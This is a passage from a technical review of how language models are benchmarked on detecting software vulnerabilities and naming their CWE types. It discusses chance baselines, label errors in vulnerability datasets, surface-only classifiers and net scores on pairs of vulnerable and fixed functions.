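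Leaving out unreadable answers can also inflate a score. The best setting for the program with a race condition had a recall of 11%, but only nine of its 100 answers were readable, and one of those was correct. The five models produced 1,926 readable answers for that program in total, two of which named the right type. Guessing one type at random for each answer would have produced 2.3 correct answers on average. The 11% therefore came entirely from choosing the best setting and leaving out unreadable answers.

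To avoid this, a tester can count every unreadable answer as wrong, which is the same as multiplying the accuracy on readable answers by the share of answers that are readable. In Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi's *JevVibe* (2026), which compares how well eight models name weakness types, CodeLlama-34B has an accuracy of 17.5% on the 71% of examples for which it gave a readable answer. Its accuracy over all examples is 12.4%.

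### Credit for near misses

Some tests give credit for naming a closely related type, which can be fair but raises the chance level. For example, *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) treats stack-based overflow (CWE-121), heap-based overflow (CWE-122) and out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) as equivalent. The Sandia experiment had one program of each, so always answering CWE-121 would score 1 out of 36 (2.8%) under exact scoring and 3 out of 36 (8.3%) with credit for the other two.

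The catalogue's hierarchy can also make errors look closer than they are. *Calibration Without Comprehension* classifies 86.5% of the answers on its 2025 set as lateral errors, meaning they were at the right level of the hierarchy but on the wrong branch. Many of these errors must have been distant, because the average distance between the answer and the correct type was 4.95 steps for Llama 3.1 and 6.22 for Qwen3-Coder. Siblings are only two steps apart, one up to the shared parent and one down. The paper does not report the average distance after shuffling the labels, which would be a useful comparison.

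### Labels and how people make them

When a benchmark has wrong labels, even a model that identifies every weakness correctly can't get a perfect score. Many benchmarks take their labels from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which assigns CWE types to published vulnerabilities. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) audited 15,556 of these labels, using a tool built on language models to compare each label with the vulnerability's description, fix and code.

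The NVD label exactly matched the tool's answer in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4% it differed but was defensible, for example because it was broader, and in 3.6% it contradicted the evidence. In the other 15.3% the label was right and the tool was wrong. If these judgements are correct, a reader who always found the best-supported type would match the NVD label in only about 65% of cases. However, when the researchers manually reviewed the 564 labels that the tool flagged as inconsistent with the evidence, they confirmed only 434 as wrong.

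Label reliability varies greatly between types. The exact-match rate was 89% for cross-site scripting and 84% for SQL injection, but 22% for use after free. It was zero for improper input validation (CWE-20), a broad entry that MITRE discourages as a label. Injection weaknesses also tend to have the clearest surface cues, such as SQL text. A model may therefore score higher on them than on memory weaknesses because the cues are clearer and the labels more reliable, even if it understands them no better.

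Errors in training data can also lower a model's score, because a model that has learned a wrong label may be marked wrong for repeating it. *Calibration Without Comprehension* checked 281 samples from three popular training sets against its own manually reviewed labels and found that about 30% had the wrong CWE type.

When pattern-matching rules produce the labels, a high score may show only that a model agrees with those rules. *LLMVul* (2026) contains 21,430 C and C++ functions written by language models. Three static analysis tools vote on whether each function is vulnerable. The CWE type then comes from one of the tools in a fixed order of priority, starting with Semgrep, which searches code for patterns. Another of the tools, Flawfinder, flagged most of the vulnerable functions simply for calling a dangerous function. Human raters checked only 100 functions. A model that had learned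 to associate function names with weakness types could reproduce many of these labels.

Anyone judging a benchmark should find out whether its labels come from people who traced the flaw, from a database entry or from a rule. If a rule assigned the labels, the surface-only baseline should include that rule.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Published scores look very different depending on the chance level used for comparison. The table below gives the best single-model results on six tests from five papers, including *VULREAD* by Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026), who trained models to link code to weakness types.

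| Test | Best model | Score | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues, 8 types | Codestral | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| *Calibration Without Comprehension*, 5 families | StarCoder2 | 61.0% | 20% |
| *Calibration Without Comprehension*, 19 types | GPT-4.1-mini | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| Mukhtar and colleagues, 267 types | VulReaD with Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Rezvani and colleagues, 50 types | GPT-5.6-Sol | 49.5% | 2% |
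| Nong and colleagues, 842 types | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 0.12% |

StarCoder2's 61.0% is the clearest case of a high score that means little. Always answering CWE-664 would have scored 60.2%, a difference of less than one of the 103 samples. StarCoder2 also never named the exact type as its first choice.

Micro accuracy counts every sample equally, so common families dominate it. Macro accuracy averages the accuracy for each family, so rare families count as much as common ones. With five families, a model that always gives the same answer would score 20% on macro accuracy, because it would be right about one family and wrong about the other four. The best model by this measure, GPT-4.1-mini, reached 23.8%. On the older part of the benchmark, which has nine groups, the models scored between 9.7% and 19.3%, while a constant answer would score 11.1%.

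The published counts imply that about a third of the 2025 samples are use after free (CWE-416). Always naming that type would score roughly 34% on exact types, more than twice GPT-4.1-mini's 14.7%. The paper's abstract gives a best score below 1.3%, which conflicts with the 14.7% in its results, but both figures are well below 34%.

Mukhtar and colleagues report micro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall over all answers. On three datasets with 140 to 267 weakness types, ordinary fine-tuning scored from 1.8% to 6.4%. Always naming the most common type might do as well, because the types are so unevenly distributed. Their own method, VulReaD, scored from 18.7% to 25.2%. It relies on a knowledge graph that links weakness types to function names, library names and other features that often occur with them. A context-only predictor would use the same associations, so the improvement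 could come from better use of surface cues. Comparing VulReaD with the best context-only predictor would help to test this.

Claude Opus 4.6 had to choose from a much harder list and scored 74%, while always guessing the most common type would have scored at most 9% on the 100 vulnerabilities. But Nong and colleagues gave it the published information about each vulnerability as well as code, and descriptions often name the flaw or its effects. They also kept a vulnerability only if two of them agreed that its NVD label was clearly right, which probably made the test easier. The result shows that the model can match a documented vulnerability to the catalogue, which is a different task from finding the weakness in code alone. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46% with the same information.

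Rezvani and colleagues come closest to testing how well a strong model can name a weakness type from code. They used 1,916 examples from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark and gave each model the names and descriptions of all 50 types. GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the right type first in 49.5% of cases and among its top five in 81.4%. Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of generating text, scored 45.8% and 83.6%. Uniform guessing would score 2% and 10%.

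The top-five scores are weak evidence that a model can do more than narrow down the possible weakness types. If surface cues leave five candidates or fewer, a model can list them all and always include the right one. Ranking them correctly requires more information. When GPT-5.6-Sol's top five included the right type, the model ranked that type first 61% of the time, compared with 20% for a random order. Knowing which types are common could explain part of that difference.

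The prompt for GPT-5.6-Sol also included the original programming task, which may have contained further cues. Each CyberSecEval example comes from a known insecure coding pattern associated with a CWE type. Rezvani and colleagues call this type a "benchmark label" and do not assume that anyone has verified it by hand. If a call to a particular function is enough to assign the label, a model that recognises the call will answer correctly without checking whether the program uses it safely.

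## Building baselines that see only the surface

A chance level built from surface cues accounts only for the cues the tester lists, and it is easy to overlook some. The tester can instead train a classifier on surface cues alone, so that it learns which ones are useful. To do this, the tester turns each program into a list of features, such as how often each word occurs, trains an ordinary classifier on programs with known labels, and scores it on other programs. The classifier never receives the order of the statements or the path of the data, so it cannot use either.

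If a surface-only baseline scores as high as a language model, that score doesn't require working out what the code does, though the model may still have done so. Two studies have compared published models with such baselines. Both tested whether models could tell if code was vulnerable, not whether they could identify the type of weakness.

### Too little code to decide

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a function shown alone was vulnerable. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this reliably. One of their examples, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, is a function that divides by its argument `num_splits`. It crashes if the argument is zero, but only the calling code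 determines whether that can happen.

To find out how often a function's vulnerability depends on code outside it, researchers drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of them spent more than 150 hours on the patches and vulnerability reports. Only 151 of the 300 functions were actually the source of a vulnerability, and recognising each of those 151 required code from outside the function. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

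This standard is strict because almost any C function that accepts a pointer will fail it. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a lower estimate: its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (72%) as requiring outside evidence, most often the body of a function that the code calls. The judge also received a summary of the confirmed defect, which probably made more cases look decidable without such evidence. Still, by both estimates, most vulnerable functions cannot be judged from their own code alone.

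Missing context should matter less for naming the type of weakness. If the TensorFlow function has a flaw at that line, the flaw is a division by zero, whatever the callers do.

Some researchers have responded by supplying the context. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that 13 language models scored close to random guessing on isolated functions and better when given the surrounding code. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026), a system that adds context and reasoning beat a model limited to single functions by an average of 12.7 accuracy points across common weakness types. However, the system uses a model with 32 billion parameters, while the single-function model has 125 million, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to context. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports the conditions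 under which a function would be vulnerable instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

### Word counts against the best published models

If single functions contain too little information, something else must explain the high scores in the literature. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, only on how many times each word occurs in a function. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop.

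The main measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The last column below is the F1 score for flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

| Dataset and measure | Word counts | Best published model | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 86% | 96% (DeepDFA) | 9% |
| Devign, F1 | 62% | 68% (SNOPY) | 65% |
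| Devign, accuracy | 63% | 68% (PDBERT) | 48% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11% | 48% (CodeT5 Small) | 10% |

The F1 scores on Devign are of little use because nearly half of its functions are labelled "vulnerable". Flagging every function gives a higher F1 than the word-count baseline and comes within about three points of the best model. Accuracy is more informative. Labelling every function "safe" would be 52% accurate, and the word-count baseline achieves roughly 70% of PDBERT's improvement over that figure.

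BigVul provides the strongest evidence of a shortcut. The manual check strengthens it, because only 39 of the 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable really were. A perfect detector would therefore flag about 39% of the labelled functions, so its F1 could not exceed 56% even with no false alarms. If the true share were 50%, the limit would still be 67%. A model with an F1 of 96% must be flagging many functions that are labelled vulnerable but are not, so it must have learned something else that sets them apart.

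On DiverseVul, a gradient boosting classifier using word counts could not match CodeT5 Small, but CodeT5 Small may still rely on other surface cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this problem on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. A model given only the second sentence got some examples wrong, but one that also received a single noun from the first sentence got them right, so those examples contained a shortcut that the weaker baseline missed. In code, a call to `strcpy` might be a useful cue only in combination with a nearby word that the baseline does not receive.

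A low F1 can also come from a badly chosen threshold. When only 5% of functions are vulnerable, a classifier may rarely give any function more than a 50% probability of being vulnerable, so a 50% threshold would flag almost nothing. Testers should choose the baseline's threshold on separate validation data, as they would for the model.

### Twenty-three measurements and no words

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) gave their baseline even less information. They reduced each function to 23 numbers, including counts of its loops, `goto` statements, local variables, memory allocations and pointer operations. They left out all library names, function names and strings. A program then spent ten minutes searching for the best combination of standard classifiers.

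The data come from PrimeVul, a set of 224,533 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. The training set contains older code and the test set contains newer code. Each figure below is the average of ten runs.

| Predictor | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.6% |
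| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not published | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | none | 4.4% |

The gap between UniXcoder and the metrics is well within the variation between runs. On a second measure, which does not depend on a threshold, the metrics scored slightly higher, at 13.8% compared with 13.3% for UniXcoder.

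A classifier given only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the F1 score of a classifier given all 23 metrics. Seven other metrics, each used alone, reached more than 75%. Leaving out any one metric from the full set made little difference. This is probably because most of the metrics rise with the length of the function, so one can substitute for another.

### Do the models use the same information?

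Weissberg and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned models relied on much the same information as the metrics, and they ran four checks. First, they tried to reconstruct the metrics from the models' internal representations of the code. A linear formula accounted for 91% of the variance in syntax tree size when applied to UniXcoder's representations and 80% when applied to CodeGen 2.5's, so this information was available to the models. Second, they found that the models' predictions correlated with the metrics.

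Third, they added the 23 metrics to each model's internal representation and retrained its final layer. F1 changed by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, which is unsurprising because the models already had most of this information. Together with the equal scores, though, the result suggests that UniXcoder did not also use a good understanding of the code, which should have let it clearly beat the metrics.

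The fourth check was meant to establish cause and effect. The researchers took the previous and next versions of each function from its project's history. They recorded how much the metrics and the model's prediction changed between versions, then fitted a linear formula to predict the change in prediction from the changes in the metrics. R², the share of the variation in prediction changes that the formula accounts for, was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, but close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

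"Causal" is too strong a word for this result because a real commit changes many things at once. If a programmer adds a buffer and copies user input into it, the function gains a local variable and may also gain a buffer overflow. A model that traced the data would then change its prediction too. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that hidden variables could lead them to overestimate or underestimate the effect. Adding unused variables to otherwise unchanged code would isolate the effect of the variable count far better.

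The two largest models are also an exception to the general conclusion. Weissberg and colleagues think these models more likely used other simple features than analysed the code more deeply, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores. This is plausible, but they infer it from low scores, and the experiment did not identify any such features.

### What equal scores leave open

A language model and a surface-only baseline can have the same F1 score but find different vulnerabilities. Suppose each finds 20 of 100 vulnerable functions and raises the same number of false alarms. They may have found the same 20 functions, or two sets of 20 with no overlap. A comparison should therefore report how often both are right, how often only one is right, and how the model performs on the functions the baseline gets wrong.

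Risse and colleagues interpret their baseline inconsistently. They write that they did not prove that the best models rely on surface features, but later call these features "the only plausible explanation" for the models' good performance. The cautious claim is easier to defend, except on BigVul, where the wrong labels are separate evidence for the stronger one.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this inference directly on the same sentence-pair task in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A model that received only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and one that received both was right 91% of the time. The researchers then took examples that a simple baseline had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answer. The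 full model was right on about 73% of these edited pairs, so it had learned to use both sentences even though one would have been enough for most of the data. It was right on only 42% of the pairs that changed from "neutral" to "follows".

The result may not hold for code, because *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that reliance on partial input varies with the task and the data. Still, it shows that a strong baseline is a reason to investigate a model further but cannot establish how the model works.

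How the models were trained also limits what the code-metrics result shows. The five models that matched or approached the metrics had been fine-tuned on PrimeVul, so they could have learned that dataset's cues. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were given only instructions, and on a sample of 2,000 functions they did little better than random guessing, so there was almost no success for surface cues to explain. Both are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

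Results on detection don't carry over to naming types either. *Calibration Without Comprehension* found that DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of its models at detection, gained the most in naming broad CWE families. The useful cues are also likely to differ. The number of local variables may hint that a function is risky, but it hardly distinguishes SQL injection from cross-site scripting. A database library helps distinguish them, though it is a poor sign of whether the function is risky. A baseline for naming types therefore needs different features, and it could be much stronger than these two baselines.

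### The missing baseline for naming types

The closest precedent is *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007), which predicted which parts of Mozilla were vulnerable using only their imports and function calls. The predictor found about half of the vulnerable components, and about two thirds of its warnings were correct. Of the 14 components that imported `nsNodeUtils.h`, 13 had needed security fixes. The researchers stressed that importing a file does not cause a vulnerability. They thought imports showed what kind of work a component does, and that some kinds are riskier than others.

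To predict a CWE type, a baseline would use the same features plus string constants. For C and C++, Neuhaus and colleagues count every `#include` line as an import and every name followed by parentheses as a call, unless the name is a keyword such as `if` or the start of a function definition. The tester should then remove duplicates and sort each list alphabetically, so that its order carries no information about the program's logic.

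Applied to the vulnerable bookshop function, this leaves:

```text
imports: sqlite3
calls:   execute, fetchone
strings: "'", "SELECT price FROM books WHERE title = '", "title"
```

The strings still reflect some of the program's logic. A query that breaks off after a quotation mark and a separate string containing only a quotation mark suggest that the program inserts something between them. In the repaired function, the query ends in a question mark instead. The baseline is therefore worth running twice, once with full strings and once with each string replaced by a broad description such as "SQL text".

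Names and strings can also reveal the label. In Juliet, a widely used collection of test programs, function names include the words "good" and "bad". *VulnLLM-R* (2025) replaced names containing these words or "cwe" with random seven-character strings. Without that step, a baseline's score would reflect the labels left in the names.

For the classifier, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) describes a method that would need little change. It trains a logistic regression and a random forest to predict CWE types from written descriptions. The features are at most 50,000 single words and word pairs, weighted by how distinctive they are. Both models choose among the 100 most common types and "other", which always counts as an error.

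Overall accuracy can hide a baseline's poor results on rare weakness types, because common types dominate the score. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, a word-count baseline nearly matched a small language model on accuracy. It fell well behind when every type counted equally, with an F1 of 0.45 against the model's 0.61. Testers should therefore report results for rare types separately.

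A surface-only classifier's results also depend on which programs it trains on. Binkley, Moonen and Isaacman (2022), in *Featherweight Assisted Vulnerability Discovery*, predicted vulnerable functions from the words in their names alone, and found those words most useful within a single project, where programmers share a vocabulary. A classifier might also learn that one project's weaknesses are mostly buffer overflows. If the language model was fine-tuned on a benchmark, the classifier should train on the same data, but if the model is only prompted, a classifier trained on other projects is a fairer comparison.

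No baseline is always best. In *Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Jimenez, Papadakis and Le Traon (2016) found that included files and function calls best predicted future vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. When they split the data at random, word counts predicted best. Code metrics generally did poorly. A tester should run several baselines and compare the language model with the strongest.

*ROMEO* (2021), which detects weaknesses in compiled programs, suggests a way to check for leaks by testing a detector on a weakness that its input should not reveal. One of its weakness types is a suspicious comment (CWE-546), which compiling removes. ROMEO scored 96.9% on the whole test but only 77.4% on the 31 programs of this type, where always answering "safe" would score 80.6%, so there was no sign that anything else revealed the answer. A baseline that names weakness types could be tested on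 programs that assign a value where they should compare two (CWE-481), because imports, calls and strings should not reveal this mistake. If the baseline names that type correctly more often than its general tendency to give that answer would explain, the input contains a leak.

### Giving the language model the same cues

A trained classifier may be too weak a baseline because it learns only from its training programs, while a language model was trained on text about thousands of libraries. The second half of the test therefore gives the language model itself the three lists, without the program, and asks for the most likely CWE type.

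Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests, without the questions. All the models scored well above random guessing. Some used crude tricks, but often they inferred the missing question and answered that. On a school science test, when models inferred a question and got the right answer, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time.

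A model given only `sqlite3`, `execute` and half a query might infer the usual program and identify its flaw. That takes skill, but the answer still cannot depend on the real program's logic, so the score is a fair measure of how well this model can do from the cues alone.

The model should be allowed to reason at length in both conditions. Reasoning raised scores when the question was withheld in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, so a baseline without reasoning could be too low. The model may also rely on memory, which *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) considered as an explanation for earlier results of this kind. If a string contains the name of a well-known project, the model may recall a published vulnerability. Removing such names and using code newer than the model's training data would reduce this risk.

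The following invented scores show how to read the results.

| Classifier, cues only | Language model, cues only | Language model, full code | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 60% | The test requires little beyond the cues |
| 30% | 55% | 60% | The same, but the classifier was too weak to show it |
| 60% | 25% | 60% | Training reveals cues that the language model may not use |
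| 25% | 25% | 60% | The model uses something in the removed code |

In the first two cases, the 60% is not evidence that the model recognises weaknesses from what code does, though it may be able to. In the third, the benchmark is unsuitable for models fine-tuned on it, but a prompted model's score may still be informative.

The fourth case is the most favourable, but the removed code also contains surface cues, such as variable names, operators and length. A further classifier, given only the counts of every word and symbol in the full program, can test whether these cues explain the improvement. If this classifier also stays near 25%, the model probably depends on how the parts of the code fit together. If it reaches 60%, the extra cues could explain the whole improvement.

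No published study appears to have tested how well weakness types can be named from surface cues alone. Mukhtar and colleagues compared their system with other neural networks, all of which received the code itself. *The use of machine learning with signal- and NLP processing* (2010) came closer by treating source code as a raw signal, like a sound recording, and ignoring its logic. Its system's top prediction was right 83% of the time for improper input validation (CWE-20) and 43% of the time for memory buffer errors (CWE-119). But the signal contained the entire text, so the result does not show what imports, calls and strings contribute.

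Recent work has mostly done the reverse, keeping the code's logic and removing the names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that current models generally did worse on code comprehension when names were missing or misleading. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), removing names severely hurt models' ability to summarise what a program is for, but the effect was mostly small when they predicted what it does when run. Identifying a weakness could resemble either task.

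## Testing with a vulnerable function and its fix

A patched pair is a vulnerable function and the same function after the fix, like the two versions of the bookshop function. The two share most surface cues, so a model should need more than those cues to flag only the vulnerable one. Most pairs come from the history of open-source projects, which contains the code from before and after a security fix.

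Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, made this a standard test with the PrimeVul dataset. It contains 5,480 pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each function separately, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Answer for the vulnerable version | Answer for the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
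| Correct | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Both flagged | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Both cleared | Safe | Safe |
| Reversed | Safe | Vulnerable |

### The score for guessing

Suppose a model flags every function with probability p, whichever version it receives. It judges a pair correctly if it flags the vulnerable version, with probability p, and clears the fixed one, with probability 1 − p. A reversed answer requires the opposite, which is just as likely:

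- correct = p(1 − p)
- reversed = (1 − p)p
- both flagged = p²
- both cleared = (1 − p)²

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) use this rule as the chance level in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. The net score is the correct rate minus the reversed rate, so this guesser scores zero at every value of p.

The correct rate can mislead without the reversed rate. Someone who flips a coin for each function will, on average, judge 25% of pairs correctly and reverse another 25%. In 2024, GPT-4 judged 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step, and Ding and colleagues concluded that it could not outperform random guessing. The correct rate isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a model that judged 13% of pairs correctly and reversed only 1% would clearly be reacting to the fixes.

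F1 is also misleading, because it rises as a model flags more functions, even if it flags them at random. Half of the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, so a model that flags functions at random with probability p has precision 1/2 and recall p. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + 2p), which is 0.50 for a coin flip. A model that flags everything gets 0.67, even though it never classifies both functions in a pair correctly.

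The net score also equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Recall is the correct rate plus the both-flagged rate, and the false-positive rate is the reversed rate plus the both-flagged rate, so the both-flagged rate cancels out. Readers can therefore calculate net scores for studies that report only recall and false positives.

### Sixty-eight models on 1,000 pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Seven were models they accessed through an API, and 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters that they ran themselves. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority answer counted. The seven API models gave these results:

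| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.173 | 0.670 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.672 |
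| Qwen3-Coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table, but it is only 0.005 above the score for flagging every function. Its recall is 0.111 + 0.819 = 0.930 and its false-positive rate is 0.819 + 0.019 = 0.838, so it flags 88.4% of all functions.

Guessing at random while flagging 88.4% of functions would judge 10.3% of pairs correctly and reverse another 10.3%. GPT-5.2 judged 11.1% correctly, which is hardly better, but it reversed only 1.9%. Its answers for the vulnerable and fixed versions differed in 13% of pairs, and 85% of those differences were in the right direction. The model therefore reacts to some fixes, but its answer stays the same for most of them.

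Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the net score, so the standard error for n pairs is √((correct + reversed − net²)/n). For GPT-5.2 this gives a 95% interval of about 0.092 ± 0.022. With 200 pairs, a common size for such tests, the interval would be ± 0.048, and many differences between models would be too small to distinguish from noise.

The 95% interval of the net score includes zero for 37 of the 68 models, all of them among the 61 open models. Thirty models score clearly above zero, by 0.03 to 0.22, and one scores clearly below. Size explains little of the variation among the top scores, since Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.205, nearly matching Grok 4.3. Tuning for security work did not help either, as seven models tuned this way scored between −0.03 and +0.04.

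64 of the 68 models gave the two versions the same answer more often than they would if they judged each version independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. This fits most of the models but is too strong for the best ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave different answers for the two versions, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Besides surface cues, the shared text may also contain a risky operation or a second flaw that the fix did not touch.

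The seven API models also took five published pair tests, which makes 42 combinations of model and test. Across these, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate but only +0.16 with the correct rate (95% interval −0.16 to +0.46). Choosing a detector by F1 would therefore mostly mean choosing the one that flags the most functions as vulnerable.

Other details of the procedure usually mattered less. Using a second language model instead of a simple program to read the verdicts changed the correct rate by 0.001 for the median model, but the change ranged from −0.11 to +0.17 across individual models, mainly where a model's explanation contradicted its stated verdict. A tester should require a fixed verdict line and check how often it contradicts the explanation.

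### Cues in the fix itself

A vulnerable function and its fix share most surface cues, but the fix can add new ones. In 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the fixed version is longer, because fixes tend to add checks. A model could learn that a function with many checks is usually safe without working out whether the checks prevent anything. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) treats such changes in length as interference that training on pairs should exclude.

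The risk is greatest when a test gives the model both versions together. *TREAT* (2025) does this and asks for a label for each. A model that always called the shorter version vulnerable would do very well on such a test with most collections of fixes.

Even a high net score can come from quirks of the dataset. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter CodeGen2.5 on BigVul and tested it on pairs from the same dataset. It judged 40.8% of the pairs correctly and reversed 3.5%, for a net score of 37 points. But most of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, so the model must have separated at least some pairs in which neither version had the flaw. When the same model was trained and tested on PrimeVul, which has better labels and no duplicates between its training and test sets, its net score was 1 point.

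One control is to report net scores separately for fixes that lengthen the function, shorten it or leave its length about the same. Another is to include pairs from ordinary commits that added a check for reasons unrelated to security. If a model also calls the older version vulnerable and the newer one safe in those pairs, it is reacting to what a fix looks like.

### Newer models and fuller context

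Newer models have since replaced the latest ones in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, but later studies used different procedures, so their results are harder to compare. In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and two modes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on pairs from 300 real vulnerabilities. They also gave the models the code from other functions needed to understand the flaw. Where this context went beyond the code changed by the fix, the share of correct pairs rose by 5.9 to 15.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Missing context therefore explains part of the poor performance on single functions.

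Sun and colleagues also changed what counts as a correct answer, requiring a report to cite the statements essential to the flaw and describe the conditions that trigger it. This matters in one of their examples, where a function in a mail program requests memory for a list of messages, receives a null pointer if the list is empty, and later follows that pointer. The fix adds a check for that pointer, but not for another one the function uses that might also be null.

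A model that detects only the other pointer will flag both versions. A yes-or-no test records this as a failure to detect the fix, although the model may have analysed the code correctly. On a test without pairs, the same model would get credit for finding a flaw it had missed. Matching each report to the known cause solves both problems but makes the score less reliable. When Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for the matching, it agreed with human reviewers on 66% to 78% of reports, compared with 35% to 58% for accepting every report as a match.

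ChainVul reports F1 and the share of correct pairs but not the reversed rate, so the net score is unknown. Current models could well do better than those of early 2026, but these results do not show by how much.

Systems that do more than question a single model score higher. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a group of cooperating agents that first works out what the code is supposed to do and then judges 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs correctly. They found no single model in earlier studies that scored above about 22% unless it had been trained for the task. *Reva* (2026), a detector developed on PrimeVul's training pairs, reaches about 66% accuracy in cross-validation with GLM-5.3-Flash, which on balanced pairs is equivalent to a net score of 32 points. Because its developers had labelled pairs to work with, the detector may have picked up what a fix typically looks like.

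### Fine-tuning on pairs and on unrelated functions

Huang and colleagues examined what models learn from each kind of safe example. They collected 24,747 vulnerable functions and used them in two datasets. The safe examples are the fixed versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated functions from the same projects in the other. The vulnerable functions are the same in both, so any difference in results must come from the safe ones.

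They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both. In one condition the models learned to give only a verdict, and in the other they learned to write out their reasoning first. The results for Qwen3-8B are typical. All figures are percentages, and the last column is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is equivalent to a net score.

| Training | Safe examples in training | Safe examples in test | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Difference |
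|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4 | 22.8 | 83.7 | 61.6 |
| Verdict only | Unrelated | Fixed versions | 97.5 | 94.4 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| Verdict only | Fixed versions | Fixed versions | 72.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 9.9 |
| Verdict only | Fixed versions | Unrelated | 77.1 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 2.2 |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Unrelated | 61.2 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 34.5 |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Fixed versions | 63.4 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 3.7 |
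| With reasoning | Fixed versions | Fixed versions | 49.3 | 43.0 | 54.3 | 6.3 |
| With reasoning | Fixed versions | Unrelated | 50.3 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 2.1 |

The model trained on unrelated functions seems to perform well until it is tested on fixed versions of vulnerable functions. It flags 94.4% of these as vulnerable, nearly the same share as for the vulnerable versions. Huang and colleagues predicted this for a model that has learned what vulnerable code tends to be about, and they call the failure the "Semantic Trap".

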